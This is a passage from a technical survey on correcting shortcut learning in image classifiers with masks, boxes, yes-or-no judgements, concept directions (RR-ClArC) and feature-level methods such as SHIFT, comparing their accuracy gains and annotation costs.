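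The arbitrary masks work as a control because they contain no information about the shortcut. They should change nothing, and for RRR and CE they changed very little. But CDEP gained 12.2 points from them on the clothing images and 17.8 on the digits, where it gained 18.2 from correct masks, so almost all of its improvement on the digits came from something other than the annotation. A developer can run the same check before paying for masks by training once with meaningless rectangles. If accuracy improves about as much as it does with a small batch of real masks, buying more masks is a waste of money.

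RBR failed in the opposite way, losing 22 points on the digits and 37 on the clothing images. Friedrich and colleagues presume that its training collapsed. RBR also needs second-order derivatives, which made it slow and hard to tune. It did well with correct masks, but that is little help to a project whose annotators make ordinary mistakes.

Neither kind of fault penalized evidence the model needs, because a half mask contains no wrong pixels and the rectangles were in empty areas. A hurried annotator who outlines a bandage may well include the edge of the lesion, and these tests don't measure the damage that would cause.

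### Reusing masks that already exist

Some projects can avoid the cost of drawing because their images already have outlines, made for another purpose. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, used such outlines for three public collections covering breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers. Their guidance loss compares the average brightness of the explanation map inside and outside the outline:

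$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAMAL}} = \beta - \alpha, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_d H_d M_d}{\sum_d M_d}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_d H_d (1-M_d)}{\sum_d (1-M_d)}$$

Here *H* is the explanation map, with values between 0 and 1. Training raises *α*, the average of *H* inside, and lowers *β*, the average outside.

In the four-cell image, the map (1, 0, 0, 0) with a box over two cells gives *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0, so the loss is −0.5. Setting both cells to 1 lowers it to −1. CAMAL therefore tends to fill the marked region, as L1 does. This does no harm with an exact outline, because everything inside belongs to the object, but it makes CAMAL a poor match for loose boxes.

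Hundal and colleagues trained six types of network on each collection, using ten-fold cross-validation. CAMAL had higher average accuracy than the same networks without guidance in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and collection. Averaged over the six networks, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.5% on the ultrasound scans, from 83.3% to 85.7% on the pets and from 93.6% to 95.2% on the flowers. One exception was a vision transformer on the pets, whose accuracy fell from 86.6% to 84.0%.

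A comparison with much cruder regions is better evidence of how exact the regions need to be. Hundal and colleagues also guided the networks with rough regions derived from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. On the ultrasound scans, the explanation maps of the CAMAL networks had an intersection over union with the true outlines of 34% to 43%, against 2% to 3% for the CLIP-guided networks. On the pets, it was 67% to 80% against 3% to 5%. Yet average accuracy differed by only 1.8 points on the ultrasound scans, 1.3 on the pets and 0.2 on the flowers, and CAMAL had the higher accuracy in half of the combinations.

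Accurate outlines made the maps far better than rough regions did, but barely improved the predictions. The main tests had no planted shortcut, and the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so any useful background cues still worked. The result is a good reason not to pay for exact outlines on an ordinary benchmark, but it doesn't show how much they would help when a shortcut stops working.

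Dembinsky and colleagues found that guidance can improve a map without changing much else. Hundal and colleagues' tests of CAMAL partly address this concern. They blanked out pixels, starting with the most important according to the map, and measured the network's confidence. Confidence fell much faster with CAMAL than with the CLIP-guided networks, and the area under the confidence curve was 39% smaller. When they started from a blank image and restored the most important pixels first, the area was 35% larger. The bright regions in CAMAL's maps therefore seem to matter to its predictions.

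Ready-made masks nearly always outline the object, because that is what other projects need. A developer can use them to reward a model for relying on the object or penalise it for relying on anything else, but they don't mark misleading features such as a bandage. ISIC19 is an exception, since Friedrich and colleagues obtained masks of the coloured patches from the same public archive as the photographs. It is worth looking for such masks before hiring annotators.

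### One box for each finding

A single region per image is not enough when an image has several correct labels. A chest X-ray may show both an enlarged heart and a scar in the lung. If the developer merges the boxes for both into one mask, the model can use the scar to predict the enlarged heart, and the guidance loss won't penalize this.

Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, compute a separate Grad-CAM map for each finding and compare it only with the boxes for that finding. They used 15,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had boxed 14 kinds of abnormality. For each map, the loss keeps only values of at least half the maximum and measures the fraction of the remaining brightness outside the boxes. It averages this fraction within each kind of abnormality, then across kinds, so that common findings don't dominate training.

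Faruqui and Dubey's loss closely resembles the Energy loss, and is designed that way for the same reason. A rectangle around a lesion also contains healthy tissue, so the loss penalises evidence outside the box without requiring the model to fill the box. It is more lenient than the Energy loss because it ignores values below half the maximum. In the four-cell image, the map (6, 6, 2, 0) has a scaled value of only 0.33 on the bandage, so the loss is zero and a model could keep relying on a shortcut this faint.

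The table compares training without guidance to training at the strongest guidance setting tested. Micro-F1 combines precision and recall into one score, pooled over all 14 findings.

| Network | Attribution share | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 |

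A tenth of the strongest setting was enough to produce most of the gain in attribution share. EfficientNet-B1, for example, had already reached 0.553 at that level. Classification performance rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others, and some of those changes may be chance because Faruqui and Dubey trained each configuration only once. They also used Grad-CAM for both training and scoring, and tested on X-rays from the same collection without a planted shortcut. The experiment shows that class-specific boxes can change the attribution maps of quite different networks, but not that the networks would do better at another hospital.

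Guidance helped least with very small findings, where the box was much smaller than one cell of the Grad-CAM grid, as in some cases of scarring and of thickening of the lung's lining. The attribution share is also misleading in these cases, because it can be close to zero even when the map is visibly near the right place.

Drawing a box for each finding also takes longer than drawing one box per image. In the test set, the 440 X-rays with at least one abnormality had boxes for 1,561 combinations of image and finding, or about 3.5 per X-ray. At 7 seconds per box, the time measured on everyday photographs, drawing would take at least 25 seconds for each abnormal X-ray, and a radiologist who has to decide where a faint finding ends will probably need longer.

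### Choosing pieces of an explanation

Annotators can also correct a model without drawing anything. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposed CAIPI, in which the computer divides the image into pieces and the person picks out the ones the model was wrong to use. The altered copies that Friedrich and colleagues tested as CE come from this method.

CAIPI uses LIME to estimate how much each piece of an image contributes to the prediction. It then shows the user the few most important pieces. If the label is right but some of these pieces are irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant ones. For each marked piece, CAIPI makes one or more copies of the image with that piece changed and the label kept the same. It can fill the piece with random values, switch it to a specific alternative or take it from another training image of the same class. CAIPI adds the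 copies to the training set and retrains the model.

A linear classifier shows why this works. Suppose its score is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*, where *x*₁ describes the lesion and *x*₂ the bandage. Two copies of a photograph have the same *x*₁ and the same label, but *x*₂ is 1 in one and 0 in the other, so their scores differ by *w*₂. If training drives both copies to the same score, *w*₂ must be zero, and the bandage no longer affects the score. Deep networks are not linear, but training on the copies also pushes them to rely less on the bandage.

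Filling the piece from another image of the same class is risky when the shortcut is correlated with the class, because another benign photograph may well have a bandage in the same place. Random values avoid this but look unnatural. Friedrich and colleagues mention using a generative network to create realistic variants instead.

On Decoy Fashion-MNIST, Teso and Kersting's network reached 48% test accuracy without corrections. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised accuracy to 82%, and adding more copies raised it above the 85% they obtained with the input-gradient penalty. Simulated users marked every square correctly in every training image. One copy per image doubles the training set, and five copies make it six times as large, so some of the work moves from annotation to computing.

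How well feedback works depends on the kind of model. In another test, Teso and Kersting used tiny coloured images whose labels fitted two rules, and gave corrections that favoured one of them. The corrections clearly steered a classifier that tends to rely on few features, but had little effect on one that spreads its weight over many.

With CAIPI, the annotator doesn't have to draw an outline, but the feedback still records a location because each piece has a known position. If picking out a piece takes about as long as the point click timed by Bearman and colleagues, the feedback takes 2.4 seconds instead of 79. However, the annotator can't control the boundary. If LIME puts the bandage and the edge of the lesion into one piece, the annotator can't separate them, and if it doesn't highlight the bandage at all, the annotator can't mark it. LIME also produces somewhat different results each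 time it runs, so Teso and Kersting ran it ten times for each image and kept the pieces that came up most often.

### Judging whether an explanation is sound

A yes-or-no judgement takes the annotator even less effort. In *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) ask annotators whether the bright part of an explanation map contains the details needed to classify the image, and then whether it contains irrelevant details. The map counts as sound only if the first answer is yes and the second is no.

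They tried this on a classifier that sorts photographs of people by gender. An annotator reviewed 750 maps and found 232 unsound, then drew a mask of the right region for each of the 295 images with an unsound map or a wrong prediction. The counts imply that the classifier was right on 176 of the 232 images with unsound maps, so reviewing only its errors would have missed three quarters of the unsound maps.

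Their training method, GRADIA, doesn't use the yes-or-no answers as a correction in themselves. The answers determine which images need a mask and how training weighs it. For each reviewed group of images, the loss has the form

$$w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}$$

where the attention loss is the difference between the map and the mask, and the developer sets *w* separately for each group. If the prediction was right and the map unsound, Gao and colleagues suggest a *w* below 0.5, so that training concentrates on the map. They preferred the absolute difference to the squared one because it was less sensitive to careless borders.

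Three other people then judged the maps of the retrained classifiers on new images. They found 45.2% of maps sound after retraining on labels alone and 81.6% after retraining with all 295 masks. Accuracy went from 82.1% to 82.9%, which was not significant. With only the 119 masks for misclassified images, 72.4% of maps were sound. The conditions differed both in the number of masks and in how the images were chosen, so the results don't show how much of the further gain came from the yes-or-no review.

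Used this way, the judgements reduce drawing time but don't eliminate it. Gao and colleagues assumed 10 seconds per judgement when planning their study. At that pace, reviewing 750 maps takes about 2 hours, and drawing 295 masks at 79 seconds each takes another 6.5 hours. Drawing masks for all 750 images would take 16.5 hours.

People seem able to make such judgements fairly consistently. After a 15-minute video and a short quiz, each pair of the three judges reached an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.75 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. In a much simpler test by Teso and Kersting, 17 students watched a model learn to classify 3-by-3-pixel images. Without explanations, 35% of them believed it had learned the correct rule. When explanations showed it using the wrong pixels, only 12% believed this, although its predictions were the same.

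Training on the wrong-reason marks alone, by treating the bright part of each rejected map as the region to ignore, could work when the map shows only the shortcut but not when it also shows the lesion. Suppose a four-cell map is (6, 0, 2, 0), with the lesion in cell 1 and the bandage in cell 3. The annotator would rightly call it unsound, but a penalty on everything bright would fall more on the lesion than on the bandage. Gao and colleagues' two questions would at least identify this case, since the annotator would answer yes to both, and the developer could set those images aside for drawing.

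By a rough count, a mask on a 7-by-7 grid can hold up to 49 bits, because it can mark each of the 49 cells separately. A box holds just under 10 bits, because the grid has 784 possible boxes, and a yes-or-no mark holds one. Real masks hold far less than the maximum because objects are connected shapes, but the difference is still large. If the annotator has already recognised the bandage as the problem, drawing a four-click box around it takes about as long as that judgement did and gives the training procedure much more information.

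### Edited images and eye movements

An edited image can show where the relevant feature is, which a yes-or-no answer alone cannot. In counterfactual knowledge distillation, a generative model changes a photograph until the classifier's prediction flips, and a teacher, who may be a person, judges whether the true class has changed too. Suppose the edit adds a bandage to a malignant lesion and the prediction changes to benign. The annotator says that the lesion is still malignant, and the edited photograph is added to the training set with that label. The classifier then trains on an ordinary labelled image, much like CAIPI's altered copies, and the difference between the two photographs replaces a mask.

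The annotator doesn't have to name or locate the shortcut, which is useful for shortcuts that have no outline, such as a colour cast. But the answer applies to the whole edit. If the generative model adds a bandage and also smooths the border of the lesion, the annotator may no longer be able to tell what the right label is, and a specialist might have to decide. The method also depends on the generative model producing the relevant change.

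An eye tracker can record where a person looks while labelling an image, so the person doesn't have to mark anything deliberately. Software can turn the time spent looking at each area into a soft mask with values between 0 and 1, which a guidance loss can then compare with the explanation map. However, gaze recordings don't distinguish evidence from distractions. If a dermatologist glances at a bandage only to dismiss it, the mask would still include the bandage as part of the region to use. Eye tracking adds little time per image, but someone still has to separate the glances that informed the diagnosis from those that didn't.

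## One concept direction for many images

A concept direction corrects the model's use of a feature in every image at once, whereas a mask, a click or a yes-or-no judgement corrects it in one image at a time. Finding the direction requires only the network's activations and a set of tags recording whether the feature is present in each image. Each tag takes about a second.

### From presence tags to a direction

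Each layer of a network turns a photograph into a list of numbers called activations. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) used the last convolutional layer and kept each filter's highest activation across the image. This gives one number per filter, which shows how strongly the filter responded but not where. If photographs with a bandage tend to have higher values in certain filters, that shift is the concept direction, also called a concept activation vector (CAV).

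There are two common ways to compute it. The older one fits a linear classifier, such as a support vector machine (SVM) or logistic regression, that predicts the tag from the activations, and uses the classifier's weights as the direction. The other takes the covariance of each activation with the tag. For yes-or-no tags, this works out as a difference between two averages:

$$\mathbf{h} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[\mathbf{a}, t]}{\operatorname{var}[t]} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{with}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{without}}$$

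Here **a** is the vector of activations, *t* is 1 if the image contains the shortcut and 0 if it doesn't, and the bars mark averages over the two sets of images.

Dreyer and colleagues computed each direction within the one class that contained the shortcut. In the skin-lesion dataset, only 10 of the 910 photographs with a bandage are malignant (1%), compared with about 1,790 of the 2,690 without one (67%). A difference of means over the whole training set would therefore mix the effect of a bandage with about two thirds of the difference between benign and malignant lesions, and penalising that direction would teach the model to ignore the lesion. Within the benign class, about 900 photographs have a bandage and 900 don't, so this mixing mostly disappears. Tagging only those 1,800 photographs also takes half an hour instead of an hour.

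### Why an accurate classifier can give the wrong direction

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. A bandage raises the first by 1 and leaves the second alone, so the true direction is (1, 0). The darkness of the lesion, which has nothing to do with the bandage, raises or lowers both neurons equally. The activation is then

$$\mathbf{a} = t\,(1, 0) + e\,(1, 1)$$

where *e* is the darkness. For the purpose of finding the bandage, *e* is noise. Four photographs cover the possible cases if *e* is either 1 or −1.

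| Photograph | Tag *t* | Darkness *e* | Activation | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandage, dark lesion | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Bandage, pale lesion | 1 | −1 | (0, −1) | 1 |
| No bandage, dark lesion | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| No bandage, pale lesion | 0 | −1 | (−1, −1) | 0 |

The first neuron alone can't separate the two groups, because a bandaged pale lesion scores 0 and an unbandaged dark one scores 1. A classifier can fix this by subtracting the second neuron, which cancels the darkness and leaves only *t*, so its weights are (1, −1). These weights predict the tag perfectly but point 45 degrees away from the true direction.

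The difference of means doesn't have this problem. The two bandaged photographs average (1, 0) and the other two average (0, 0), so the difference is (1, 0). The darkness averages out because it is independent of the tag.

The error matters once training penalises the model for responding to the direction. If the rest of the network is a weighted sum of the two neurons, its gradient is the vector of weights, and the penalty is the square of that vector's dot product with the direction.

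| Model's weights | Output | Penalty using (1, −1) | Penalty using (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | *t*, the bandage alone | 4 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | *t* + 2*e*, bandage and lesion | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | *e*, the lesion alone | 1 | 0 |

With the classifier's direction, the penalty is zero for a model that still uses the bandage and positive for a model that uses only the lesion. Strong training on this penalty would push a good model towards a worse one. With the correct direction, the penalty is zero only for a model that ignores the bandage.

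In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result and tested it on real networks. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma photographs in ISIC2019 and trained VGG-16, an older convolutional network. When every test image had a timestamp, accuracy was 28%. Correcting the network with directions from four kinds of linear classifier raised accuracy to between 30% and 37%, while using the difference of means raised it to 69%. Accuracy on test images without timestamps fell only from 82% to 80%.

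The difference of means didn't always work best. On hand X-rays with a brightness shortcut, a ResNet-18 corrected with a logistic regression direction reached 74%, compared with 67% for the difference of means. Pahde and colleagues suspect that other useful signals were correlated with the shortcut in these images, so they would not average out as the difference of means assumes.

The developer can't judge a direction reliably by looking at it. Dreyer and colleagues made heatmaps showing which parts of an image contributed to each direction, and on three of their four datasets the heatmaps looked equally sensible for every method. To measure the directions properly, they added the shortcut to clean images and recorded how the activations changed. In VGG-16, the cosine similarity between the average change and the difference of means was over 0.9, while the classifier directions stayed below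 0.6. (A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.)

Classifier weights are still useful for finding images that contain the shortcut. In the four-photograph example, they identify the bandage perfectly, while the correct direction mixes the bandage with darkness. A developer may therefore want to use the classifier to sort photographs and the difference of means for the penalty.

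### The RR-ClArC penalty

Dreyer and colleagues built a guidance loss around the concept direction and called it RR-ClArC, short for Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation. It adds this term to the classification loss:

$$L_{\text{RR}} = \Big(\sum_{j} h_j\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}\Big)^2$$

Here *j* indexes the activations and *z* is the network's output for the image. The sum is the dot product of **h** with the gradient of *z* with respect to the activations. It measures how much the output would change if the image contained slightly more of the shortcut. Training reduces the square of this sum.

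The RR-ClArC loss is similar in structure to RRR, the loss of Ross and colleagues, which penalises the gradient at marked pixels. RR-ClArC uses activations instead of pixels, and a single direction, **h**, for all images instead of a mask for each one. Once the developer has computed **h**, the penalty applies to every training image, tagged or not.

A network with several classes has several outputs, and adding up their gradients can hide the shortcut. Suppose a bandage raises the benign score by 3 and lowers the malignant score by 3. The sum is zero, and so is the penalty. Dreyer and colleagues therefore gave each class's gradient a random plus or minus sign for each image before adding them. The combined slope is then 0 half the time and 6 or −6 the other half, so the penalty, which squares the slope, averages 18 instead of zero.

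RR-ClArC can also restrict the penalty to one class. In one experiment, a timestamp was the shortcut for "tench", a kind of fish, but numbers are also a legitimate cue for recognising digital clocks. Methods that removed the timestamp direction for all classes lowered VGG-16's accuracy on digital clocks and similar classes, while applying RR-ClArC only to "tench" preserved that accuracy.

### Experiments on four datasets

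Dreyer and colleagues planted shortcuts in three datasets and used an existing one in a fourth. They brightened hand X-rays of one age group, hid a text message in the pixel values of melanoma photographs, and added timestamps to pictures of tench. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, blonde people rarely wear collars, so a network learned to treat a collar as evidence against blonde hair.

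They trained VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 on each dataset and then corrected the models with ten more epochs of training. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy on test images that all contain the shortcut. The second column gives the percentage of training images in the affected class that contain the shortcut.

| Dataset and shortcut | Share with shortcut | No correction | RRR with masks | RR-ClArC |
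|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Age, brighter X-ray | 20% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.7% |
| ISIC2019, hidden message | 8% | 34.9% | 42.8% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet, timestamp | 50% | 43.5% | 49.6% | 62.6% |
| CelebA, collar | 6% | 82.8% | 91.2% | 92.6% |

Across all twelve combinations of network and dataset, RR-ClArC raised this accuracy by 10 to 28 points. Accuracy on images without the planted shortcut (for CelebA, on the ordinary test set) usually changed little, but EfficientNet-B0 lost 5.5 points on ISIC2019 and 4.6 on CelebA.

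RR-ClArC's lead over RRR, which uses masks, depends on the dataset. It beat RRR by 5 to 13 points on the timestamps, even though they have a clear location and a program drew exact masks for them. On the CelebA portraits, it led by only 0.6 to 2 points, which could easily be chance because most of the scores had standard errors of about 2 to 3 points. The CelebA masks also came from heatmaps of the concept direction, and a person might have drawn better ones.

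Dreyer and colleagues report the share of images with the shortcut but not the number of tags. They used every training image in the affected class, so the experiments give little evidence of how well the method works with a few dozen tags. For the three planted shortcuts, tagging took no human effort and produced no errors, because a program had inserted them and their locations were known.

Tuning the penalty weight would also be harder in practice, because validation images often contain the same shortcut as the training images. Dreyer and colleagues tried weights from 50 to 10¹² and picked the one that worked best on validation images. The chosen weights spanned at least the range from 10⁸ to 5 × 10¹¹.

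Correction helped much less with bandages, a real shortcut, than with these planted ones. Pahde and colleagues corrected networks trained on the original ISIC2019 photographs and pasted bandages onto the test images. The bandages lowered the accuracy of the uncorrected ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 by only about 5 points. Correction with the difference of means left ResNet-18 at 79% and lowered EfficientNet-B0 from 82% to 79%. In VGG-16, the share of the explanation map on the bandage fell from 51% to 31%. The networks may not have relied on the bandages enough for correction to help much. The pasted bandages also came from an automatic procedure that makes mistakes.

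P-ClArC uses the same direction without retraining, by subtracting it from the activations when the model is in use. On the X-rays, this brought VGG-16 to 77.4%, almost the same as RR-ClArC. But it lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean skin photographs from 84% to 20%, so a developer who tries it should first check accuracy on clean images.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) extended these tests in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, applying concept directions to four medical tasks, including the analysis of heart recordings, and to vision transformers as well as convolutional networks. They report reducing the networks' reliance on shortcuts in all four datasets.

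An independent comparison by Delzer and Bender (2026), *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, gives more reason for caution about everyday use. It tested RR-ClArC and four other methods with little data and very strong shortcuts. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, and counterfactual knowledge distillation, which relies on edited images, improved models most consistently. Bender helped develop that method, so another replication would be useful. The other four methods all needed tags for the shortcut, and an automatic tagging tool struggled with complex features and very small groups. The validation sets also contained too few minority images to choose settings reliably.

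### Shortcuts that have no outline

A colour tint affects the whole photograph, so a mask for it would have to mark every pixel as irrelevant. RRR would then penalise the model for responding to any pixel, leaving it no evidence it could use without penalty.

The brightness experiment shows this failure. Dreyer and colleagues changed each pixel value *v* of the affected X-rays to 0.7*v* + 76.5, so a value of 100 became about 147. With a mask over the whole image, RRR left VGG-16's accuracy at 49.8% and raised ResNet-18's by 1.6 points and EfficientNet-B0's by 5.3. RR-ClArC raised those two models' accuracy by 28 and 26 points.

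A direction can represent a tint because it records which filters respond but not where. If a yellow tint raises a colour filter from 2 to 5 on average, the direction has a value of 3 for that filter, whether the yellow covers a corner or the entire photograph. The hidden message is even harder for an annotator because it changed each pixel value by at most 7 out of 255, which people can hardly see.

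Someone still has to tag the images, and a subtle tint may be harder to tag than a bandage. If the tint comes from one device, camera or scanner records could supply the tags. For visible objects, a model that locates a concept from its name could replace some of the manual tagging.

### Where the method breaks down

The most serious limit is that a network may represent the shortcut and useful evidence in similar directions. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of beards and neckties in CelebA, which have similar directions because they often appear together in pictures of men. Suppose that, across two neurons, the necktie direction is (1, 0) and the beard direction is (0.6, 0.8). If training removes all response to the first neuron, the model can use only the 0.8 component of the beard signal.

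Erogullari and colleagues adjust the directions after fitting them to bring them closer to right angles with each other, while keeping each one close to its own concept. Suppressing a shortcut then does less harm to related concepts. However, the related concepts need tags too, so the developer has to know which ones are at risk. Pahde and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that colour patterns typical of certain lesions may be mixed up with natural skin tone in skin photographs. A dermatologist would probably have to tag those patterns.

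The choice of layer also matters. Networks tend to represent colours and edges in early layers and whole objects, such as bandages, in later ones. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues tried all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, and the advantage of the difference of means was clearest towards the end of the network. Dreyer and colleagues mostly used the last convolutional layer but describe the best choice as an open question. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reviews earlier work reporting that the same concept can give different directions in different layers, and even at different positions in the image.

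RR-ClArC also has to freeze every layer up to the one where the developer measured the direction. If those layers kept changing, the bandage would start to produce different activations and **h** would no longer point to it. Freezing them makes retraining faster. RR-ClArC added about 20% to VGG-16's training time, compared with 73% for RRR. But only the later layers can improve. In ResNet-18, little more than one linear layer follows the last convolutional layer, so the correction can change how the model weighs its existing features but can't add new ones. If the network never learned to recognise an irregular border because the bandage was an easier clue, it won't learn to do so from this penalty. Dreyer and colleagues suggest further training of the whole network on clean data, which is possible only if the developer has such data.

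### How many tags a direction needs

A direction computed from a few photographs includes their accidental features. If the only five bandaged photographs happen to show hairy skin, the direction will partly mean "hair". For a difference of means, the size of this random error follows from ordinary statistics:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{S_{+}}{n} + \frac{S_{-}}{N}$$

Here *n* is the number of images with the shortcut, *N* is the number without it, and *S*₊ and *S*₋ are the variances of the activations within each group, summed over all neurons. If *S*₊ and *S*₋ are both 1, then 10 photographs with bandages and 1,000 without give a variance of 0.101. Raising *N* to 10,000 hardly changes this, but adding ten more photographs with bandages reduces it to 0.051. When the shortcut is rare, finding more examples of it therefore reduces the variance far more than tagging more images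 without it.

Wenkmann and Garreau studied the second term. They kept the concept images fixed, repeatedly drew *N* random reference images, with *N* between 10 and 300, and measured how much the direction varied. Its variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/*N* for image, text, tabular and combined image-text models. They proved the same rate for several kinds of classifier and for the difference of means, which was the most stable for a given amount of computing. *$\alpha$-TCAV* (2026) reports the same rate but warns that scores calculated from the directions may not become stable in the same way. One such score counts the images with a positive response to the direction, and responses close to zero keep changing sign from one random draw to the next.

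*FastCAV* (2025) tested different numbers of concept images and recommends at least 60 per concept, plus an equal number of random images. This is the most useful published rule of thumb, but it is based on how accurately a direction separates images with the concept from images without it. The four-photograph example shows that a direction can separate them perfectly and still be 45 degrees off.

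*Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025) cites earlier recommendations to use fewer images, 10 to 20 from one group and 50 from another. Its own importance scores showed no clear trend, at 0.098 with 10 images, 0.084 with 20 and 0.115 with 50.

These studies measured stability, separation and importance, but not how closely the concept direction aligns with the true one. That alignment determines whether the penalty acts on the right concept, so the figure of 60 is only a starting point.

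A developer can get a better answer from the project's own images by splitting the tagged photographs into two random halves, computing a direction from each and comparing the two. If the random errors in the halves are unrelated, a cosine similarity of 0.5 between the directions implies that the direction from all the photographs has a similarity of about 0.82 to the one that unlimited tags would give. This comparison measures only random error. If bandaged lesions are also systematically paler, both directions will contain the same error. Pasting bandages onto clean photographs and measuring the change in activations, as Dreyer and colleagues did with their shortcuts, would also reveal this shared error.

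The network can also help to find more examples. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues start with a small set of tagged images and compute a first direction. They then score every other image by the dot product of its activations with that direction:

$$s = \mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{a}(\mathbf{x})$$

A person inspects the images with the highest scores and corrects their tags. The developer then recomputes the direction and repeats the process. This should save the most inspection time when the shortcut is rare. If 1% of 10,000 photographs contain a ruler, random inspection finds one ruler per hundred photographs on average, while a good ranking puts most of the photographs with rulers near the top. The ranking can also miss unusual examples, such as a transparent bandage that doesn't resemble the first few, so tagging a small random sample as well is worthwhile.

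### Judging neurons, prototypes and features

Annotators can tag images for whether a concept is present, and software computes a concept direction from the tags. They can also judge part of the model directly, so that one answer affects every image in which that part is active.

A single neuron is the simplest part of a model to judge. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) takes this approach, using crowd workers to help label visual features as core or spurious. The reviewer sees the images that activate a neuron most strongly, with the relevant areas highlighted, and decides whether the feature belongs to the object. If the top images for a neuron in the skin-lesion model all have a bandage highlighted, one answer identifies the problem for the whole training set. The highlighted areas can then serve as masks.

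The number of judgements equals the number of neurons times the number of reviewers. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels in its last convolutional layer. If each channel took 9 seconds to review, the same as checking a box, one person would need about five hours to review them all. Reviewing only the 20 most important channels for each of the two classes would take 6 minutes. Both times are probably underestimates, because looking at several images and naming what they share probably takes longer than checking a box.

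However, neurons don't always match concepts one to one. Several neurons may respond to bandages, so rejecting one leaves the others in place, and one neuron may respond to both bandages and pale skin. Pahde and colleagues therefore prefer directions, which can combine many neurons.

Some networks make the parts easier to judge by design. A part-prototype network learns a set of typical image parts and classifies a new image by how closely its parts match them. A shortcut can affect the output only if a prototype matches it. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli et al., 2022) uses this property in a method called ProtoPDebug. The annotator looks at each prototype beside the images it matches best and clicks on matches that show a shortcut. ProtoPDebug cuts out the rejected part, and further training discourages prototypes that resemble it. The process repeats as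 needed.

A model with two classes and ten prototypes per class would need 20 decisions in each round. Bontempelli and colleagues argue that one such decision replaces several annotations on individual images. This helps only developers who use this kind of network from the start, because a developer with an existing ResNet-50 would have to build a new model.

SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) by Marks and colleagues, applies the idea to ordinary networks, although they tested it on text. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to break activations down into many features that people can interpret more easily than neurons, then finds the features that affect the classifier's output. A person inspects each of these and switches off those irrelevant to the task by setting them to zero.

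Marks and colleagues tried SHIFT on short biographies. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in its training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could fit the labels equally well using profession or gender. For comparison, they used a balanced set with gender labels to find the 55 features that contributed most to recognising gender, and switched those off. SHIFT did equally well without retraining and without that balanced set. The person's judgements were therefore about as useful as gender labels on balanced data, which developers often don't have.

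The table compares how many judgements each approach requires.

| Judgement | What the annotator looks at | Number of judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Presence tag | one photograph | 1,800 for the benign lesions |
| Neuron label | the images that activate it most | one per neuron and reviewer |
| Rejected prototype | an image part and its best matches | one per prototype in each round |
| Feature switched off | examples that activate it | one per feature that affects the output |

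The human effort SHIFT requires depends on how many features its search finds, and later work has tried to reduce both. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which finds features with a sparse linear model. On the same biographies, it matched or slightly exceeded SHIFT's accuracy with fewer features and much less computation.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the person with a language model that checks the 50 features most closely linked to the shortcut. The scores before and after this check had a correlation of 0.81, and the language model accepted most of the features. The check may therefore add little once labels for the shortcut have narrowed the list. But the correlation doesn't show that the unchecked features are harmless to remove in any one model. If one of them also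 carried evidence about the lesion, switching it off would do the same damage as penalising a badly fitted direction.

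## How few corrected images are enough

Retraining on a mask for a single image can change the model's predictions on thousands of others. How widely a correction generalises depends on how the model computes its output, and a linear model is the most favourable case.

### Why one mask can repair a linear model

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_d w_d x_d + b$$

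For a linear model *f*, the gradient for pixel *d* is the weight *w*<sub>d</sub> in every image. Suppose *f* scores malignancy in four-pixel photographs and has weights (2, 0, −3, 0). The lesion is always in pixel 1 and the bandage is always in pixel 3. An annotator marks pixel 3 in one photograph. The squared gradient there is 9, and training can bring it to zero only by setting the third weight to zero. That removes the bandage's effect on every photograph, including those nobody has reviewed, so marking pixel 3 in a second photograph would add nothing.

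This works only if the bandage stays in the same place. The model has a separate weight for each pixel, so a mask over pixel 3 doesn't correct the weight for pixel 4 if the bandage sometimes appears there. In Decoy MNIST the grey square can be in any of four corners, so a linear model would need at least four masks. An annotator who picked images at random would need about eight images on average to see every corner.

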